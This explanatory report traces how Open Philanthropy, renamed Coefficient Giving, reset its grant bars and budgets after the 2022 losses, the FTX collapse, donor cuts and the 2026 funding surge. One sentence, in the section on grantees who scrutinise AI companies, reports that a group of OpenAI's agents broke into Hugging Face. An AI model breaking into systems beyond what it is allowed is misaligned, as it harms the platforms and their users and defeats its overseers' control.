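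Much of the growth comes from larger grants. Most of the organization's GCR grants above $20 million date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is slightly more than the technical safety total for 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, received $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received in the previous four.

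A typical grant now needs active approval from just one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The long delay over lead exposure is a good argument for moving faster. But shorter investigations give staff less chance to notice problems, and the organization has not reported reviving the impact evaluation work it shelved in 2021.

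Staff time is the main limit on growth, as it was in 2024. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and it is looking for more experienced people who can build new programs. It is also trying to get others to start organizations it can fund. *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, is a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. Coefficient Giving hopes many of them will come from the AI companies.

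Some grantees now investigate those same companies. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. Stan (2026) warned in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that funding for independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was coming to depend on investors' valuations of those companies. Berger had told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Redwood's current grant doesn't depend on either sale, but a fall in AI company valuations could reduce the new donations that Coefficient Giving is preparing its grantees to receive.

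## How did the 2022 market fall and the collapse of FTX change funding priorities?

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half in 2022, and the collapse of FTX that November removed another large funder of work on catastrophic risks. Staff raised the cost-effectiveness bar in both the global health and wellbeing portfolio and the global catastrophic risks portfolio. They planned to double their catastrophic risk grants, and they cut support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year. In 2026 Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, increased that support again, committing $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations.

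### Two losses in one year

Much of the fall in assets came from Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which Moskovitz still held a lot of stock. Berger reported that by March 2024 the assets had recovered half of their losses, which left them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Moskovitz was gradually moving money out of Meta, so swings in its share price mattered less than before.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in early 2022. The fund soon supported some of the same organizations as Open Philanthropy. When FTX failed, many of the fund's grantees had planned around money that never arrived or that they had to give back.

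Open Philanthropy had never taken donations from FTX, and shortly before the collapse Karnofsky had publicly warned against taking effective altruism's core ideas to extremes. But staff had relied on FTX in their planning. Berger admitted that they had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. He did not explain how they had arrived at that forecast.

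In November 2022 Karnofsky paused most new GCR commitments, except for existing promises and urgent grants that looked very strong. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. Some had received their money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Staff judged these applications by the usual standard and warned that many might not meet it. Berger later wrote that the program had found strong opportunities, but he didn't say how many grants it led to or how much they cost.

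### Ranking old grants to set a new bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how staff had chosen a new bar for GCR grants. Team leads ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, plus some that FTX's funders had made. They ranked one grant above another if they would keep it when they could make only one of the two. Karnofsky merged the lists and divided the grants into tiers to show which ones staff would have made on a given budget.

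To choose a budget, staff calculated how long the money would last at different rates of spending. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends 8% of its starting capital every year runs out in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% runs out in about 50. Staff assumed that work on global catastrophic risks would get 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's money. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund grants in the fifth tier under certain conditions, such as when a grant would take little time to investigate.

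Only about 40% of recent spending on global catastrophic risks had gone to grants in the top four tiers, and about 70% to the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money would have passed the new bar. He added that the bar had risen a long way, so the other 45% had not gone to bad grants.

Karnofsky called ranking grants into tiers "very messy". In theory he would have preferred to estimate every grant's value per dollar, but he had seen several attempts and trusted none enough to act on it. Some readers on the EA Forum asked him to publish the tiers, so that founders would know what Open Philanthropy might fund and other donors could fill the gaps. Others replied that people would read a low tier as a verdict on the whole organization, when staff had ranked only one grant to it. A few grantees offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their tiers. Karnofsky said he could give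 little public detail because staff had defined the bar by comparison with specific grants.

### What a bar of 2,000 means

The GHW bar is a number, based on comparing a grant with the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Staff assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500 a year. A program that gave cash to such people would score about 100, before counting its running costs.

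Staff roughly doubled the GHW bar, from about 1,000 to about 2,000, mainly because assets had fallen. Each dollar now had to do as much good as $2,000 given to people earning $50,000, or 20 times as much as the cash program above. For health grants, Berger put this at about $50 per extra year of healthy life. Together, these figures imply that staff value a healthy year at about $100,000 ($50 times 2,000), in dollars given to people earning $50,000. At the old bar, they would have paid up to $100 for the same year.

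### Why the losses favored catastrophic risks

At the end of 2022, staff began reviewing how Open Philanthropy should divide its money between Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) and Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR). The split until then had been about 70/30 in favor of GHW, mostly because there were few good ways to spend more on GCR. Staff concluded that the market fall and the collapse of FTX both strengthened the case for GCR, for different reasons.

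The argument about FTX assumes diminishing returns. When staff lack clear data on a field, they assume that the good its funding does grows with the logarithm of total funding, F. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to 1/F. Suppose staff expected donors to spend $40 billion on a field, and now expect only $20 billion. The best projects still get funded, but many good ones do not, so the next dollar does twice as much good. The end of the Future Fund cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of GCR funding by more than half, so by this formula an extra dollar would do more than twice as much good as staff had thought.

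But the $40 billion in this example never existed. Staff had been undervaluing the projects because they expected someone else to pay for so many of them, and FTX's failure did not make the projects any better. The size of the correction also depends on a rough rule of thumb and on a new forecast of future giving by the same people whose last forecast was badly wrong.

The fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets mattered because of how grants compared with the bar. Berger thought most GHW grants were close to it, while GCR grants ranged from far above it to far below. For example, if each portfolio had five possible $10 million grants and the bar started at 100, the GHW grants might score 95, 102, 105, 108 and 120, and the GCR grants 10, 40, 150, 400 and 900.

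| Bar | GHW spending | GCR spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | $50 million | $30 million |
| 100 | $40 million | $30 million |
| 110 | $10 million | $30 million |

In the example, a slightly higher bar removes most of the GHW spending and none of the GCR spending. But Karnofsky estimated that 30–60% of actual recent GCR spending would have failed the new bar. This could still fit Berger's account if the GCR bar rose by far more than in the example, but outsiders can't check that without the tiers.

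Progress in AI also counted in favor of GCR. The public was paying much more attention to AI risk, but few other philanthropists were funding work on it. Governments were proposing laws and founding AI safety institutes, so grantees had more chances to influence policy. Berger had also come to expect larger effects from AI.

### The new budget

Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher GCR bar and aim to roughly double GCR spending over the next few years, if enough grants met the bar. Staff estimated that the supply of such grants had been growing by about 50% a year, though there were early signs of slowing. If growth stopped, they would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and they had not decided which. GCR grants rose little in 2023, while the organization hired people to make more of them.

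GiveWell's recommended charities lost the most funding. Open Philanthropy promised GiveWell $300 million in total for 2023 to 2025, less than it had allocated for 2022 alone. Staff planned to maintain or increase their other Global Health and Wellbeing programs. Since 2019, they had been looking for causes where research or advocacy could do more good per dollar than direct aid, though with a higher risk of failure. GiveWell had also attracted other large donors, who were already paying for many of its best funding opportunities.

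In May 2023, Berger expected to finish the year with a "house view" on how to divide the money. In his March 2024 review, he gave the direction of the change but no new percentages, and said the organization expected to revisit the decision before the end of 2026.

On the EA Forum, one reader objected that doubling was far too cautious when many forecasters expected transformative AI within ten years. A staff member replied that the main limit on AI grants was a lack of people to make them. Another reader complained that Berger had said nothing about how GHW money was divided between people and animals. He estimated that chicken welfare campaigns did hundreds of times as much good per dollar as the bar required. A member of the communications team referred him to a colleague's earlier comment.

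### Wytham Abbey

Expectations about FTX also led Open Philanthropy to recommend two grants totaling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) to buy, renovate and run Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house in Oxford. Effective Ventures, a charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, received the grants and bought the house in April 2022, a purchase Berger came to regret. It was meant to host conferences and workshops more cheaply and easily than hired private venues could. FTX was making huge commitments to the same community at the time, so money seemed plentiful and Open Philanthropy had lowered its bar for funding.

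After FTX collapsed, the grant would no longer have met Open Philanthropy's bar for funding. Effective Ventures had agreed in advance to sell the house if it proved not to be cost-effective enough, and Open Philanthropy now asked it to do so. Berger did not think the grant's falling below the bar was a big problem in itself. He argued that if a funder's expected resources halve and all its old grants still look worthwhile, it was probably spending too cautiously before.

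Berger regretted not objecting to the house purchase when he was co-CEO. He had thought it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy, so he hadn't felt it was his place to stop it. But critics could mock the house as an "effective altruist castle", and it became a symbol of hypocrisy that hurt the reputations of many people who had nothing to do with it. Berger still wanted to make big bets that might fail in embarrassing ways, but he now wanted a higher bar for grants that could look wasteful and harm other people's reputations.

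Effective Ventures completed the sale of the manor house in November 2025. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported a price of £5.95 million, citing the charity's accounts. That is about a third of the two grants, although they also paid for renovation and running costs, and the house did host events. Effective Ventures acknowledged that it had paid more for the house but chose not to wait for a better market. The proceeds will go to its own operations and other charitable projects. Berger's March 2026 letter doesn't mention the sale.

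### How the budget review delayed work on lead

The budget review contributed to Open Philanthropy's slow start on lead exposure, another mistake that Berger admitted. About half of all children in low- and middle-income countries are thought to have enough lead in their blood for the World Health Organization to recommend action. When the report Open Philanthropy had commissioned came out in 2021, GiveWell was already making grants on lead, and staff reasoned that GiveWell "had it covered".

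In July 2022 James Snowden, who had run GiveWell's work on lead exposure, moved to Open Philanthropy and was due to bring his lead grants with him. Over the next nine months, his new colleagues studied lead exposure in poorer countries, investigated how it affects health and intelligence, and compared it with other public health causes. Each study supported doing more work on lead.

By March 2023, Open Philanthropy was about to advertise for someone to run a program on lead and public health regulation. It held off because it didn't know how much budget it would have after the review. Lead got its own budget line six months later. Between the 2021 report and the start of serious work, Open Philanthropy made only three grants related to lead.

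The review therefore accounts for about six months of the two-and-a-half-year delay. Those months were probably the easiest to avoid, because staff had already done the research. Berger concluded that they should have funded the best opportunities right away, even at the risk of having to cut back later. The Lead Exposure Action Fund, which they eventually set up, more than doubled philanthropic spending on reducing lead exposure in poorer countries.

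### When the donors chose for themselves

Berger wrote in March 2024 that Tuna and Moskovitz would have a say in some decisions that staff had recently been making alone. He praised the couple for deferring to staff appropriately and expected them to continue.

A few months later, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes", which together received less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made this decision. Good Ventures' leaders had taken on too many causes, each of which took up their time and energy. Good Ventures accepted that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good.

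Neither organization published a full list of the cuts. On the EA Forum, Berger gave the example of research on whether AI systems might deserve moral concern, a new area that Good Ventures would not fund. A reader who knew of some of the cuts added wild animal welfare and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Berger apologized to the affected grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

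Moskovitz told readers that concern for his reputation, which many of them saw as his motive, was too narrow an explanation for the cuts. He said grants also took up his attention, caused him stress and used up his political influence, and he had cut areas where these burdens were heavy and his own conviction was low. He felt responsible for whatever his money supported, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave every choice to its staff.

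Moskovitz's sharpest critic was Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka described the policy as a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions, and feared that it would discourage people from following an argument wherever it led. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee, so he had needed to make broad cuts. Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his efforts to bring in other donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

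The main text of the March 2025 review doesn't mention the withdrawal. Berger came closest when he wrote that the division of grants reflected "our leadership's unconstrained recommendations" less and less, but he attributed this to working with more donors, which he said Open Philanthropy could do now that Good Ventures was near its spending goal. On the EA Forum the year before, he had said that the withdrawal sped up the search for other donors. Anyone who read only the annual reviews would not have learned this, or that the main donor had overruled staff on which causes to fund.

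Berger later wrote on the EA Forum that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on the moral status of AI and would consider proposals in a few other areas case by case.

### From $100 million to $1 billion

GiveWell had not expected Open Philanthropy's support to continue past 2025 (GiveWell, 2025). But Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, renewed its support that December and increased the new commitment almost sixfold seven months later.

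| Date of decision | GHW bar | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | About 1,000 | $350 million |
| October 2023 | About 2,100 | $300 million over three years |
| December 2025 | About 2,000 | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | About 1,000 | $1 billion for 2026 |

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reported that Good Ventures' assets had grown by about half since the end of 2023, which probably put them above their 2021 level. The bar for funding hardly changed at first, partly because staff had found better ways to spend the extra money. They renewed their support for GiveWell mainly because they had changed how they compared its grants with their own.

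Researchers at GiveWell and Coefficient Giving had each scored a sample of the other's grants. They roughly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did. In a similar exercise in 2022, the gap had been only 27%. Staff gave both sides' views equal weight and adopted a larger correction. They also found that more of the benefit of GiveWell's grants came from better health, which Coefficient Giving values more highly than GiveWell does. Together, these changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. The 2023 cut may therefore have been too deep, because it rested partly on a comparison that staff now think was too hard on GiveWell.

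The July increase had more to do with expected future giving. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) predicts a large rise in donations from Good Ventures and others. If so, the cheapest ways to save lives will soon attract plenty of donors, so it makes sense to fund them now and help charities grow before the money arrives. Staff also thought that AI, if all goes well, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid later. Good Ventures had also long wanted to spend faster.

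As the theory predicts, halving the bar to 1,000 let in many more GiveWell grants at once, because GiveWell has many possible grants of similar value. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecast that its total grants might reach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. In August, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving announced $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever and was partly funded by the new commitment.

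GiveWell has also lowered its bar, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. Coefficient Giving converts its own bar of 1,000 to only about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. If that is right, GiveWell's weakest grants would still be better than Coefficient Giving's weakest GHW grants, which suggests giving GiveWell even more. Coefficient Giving's staff said that if the gap lasted, they would consider giving GiveWell more or raising their own bar.

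As with the mistake over FTX, the plan depends on a forecast of other people's giving, but this time staff have stated the risk openly. Much of the expected money depends on very volatile assets. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats a result near zero as about as likely as one far above the forecast, and calls the increase a "one-off surge". If the money never comes, charities that expanded may have to shrink again, but the bed nets and vaccines will still have saved lives.

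Eric Dalva argued on the EA Forum that the money would do more good over ten years in fields such as AI, biosecurity or American democracy. Another reader replied that Coefficient Giving had far more than $1 billion to give away, so the commitment might not reduce funding for those fields. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026, which supports the reply. But Berger wrote that March that staff still faced some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

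The review of the split between portfolios, due before the end of 2026, should cover those decisions. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published it as of mid-November. Both portfolios have grown greatly in the meantime, and the organization has not said what share of its money each should receive.
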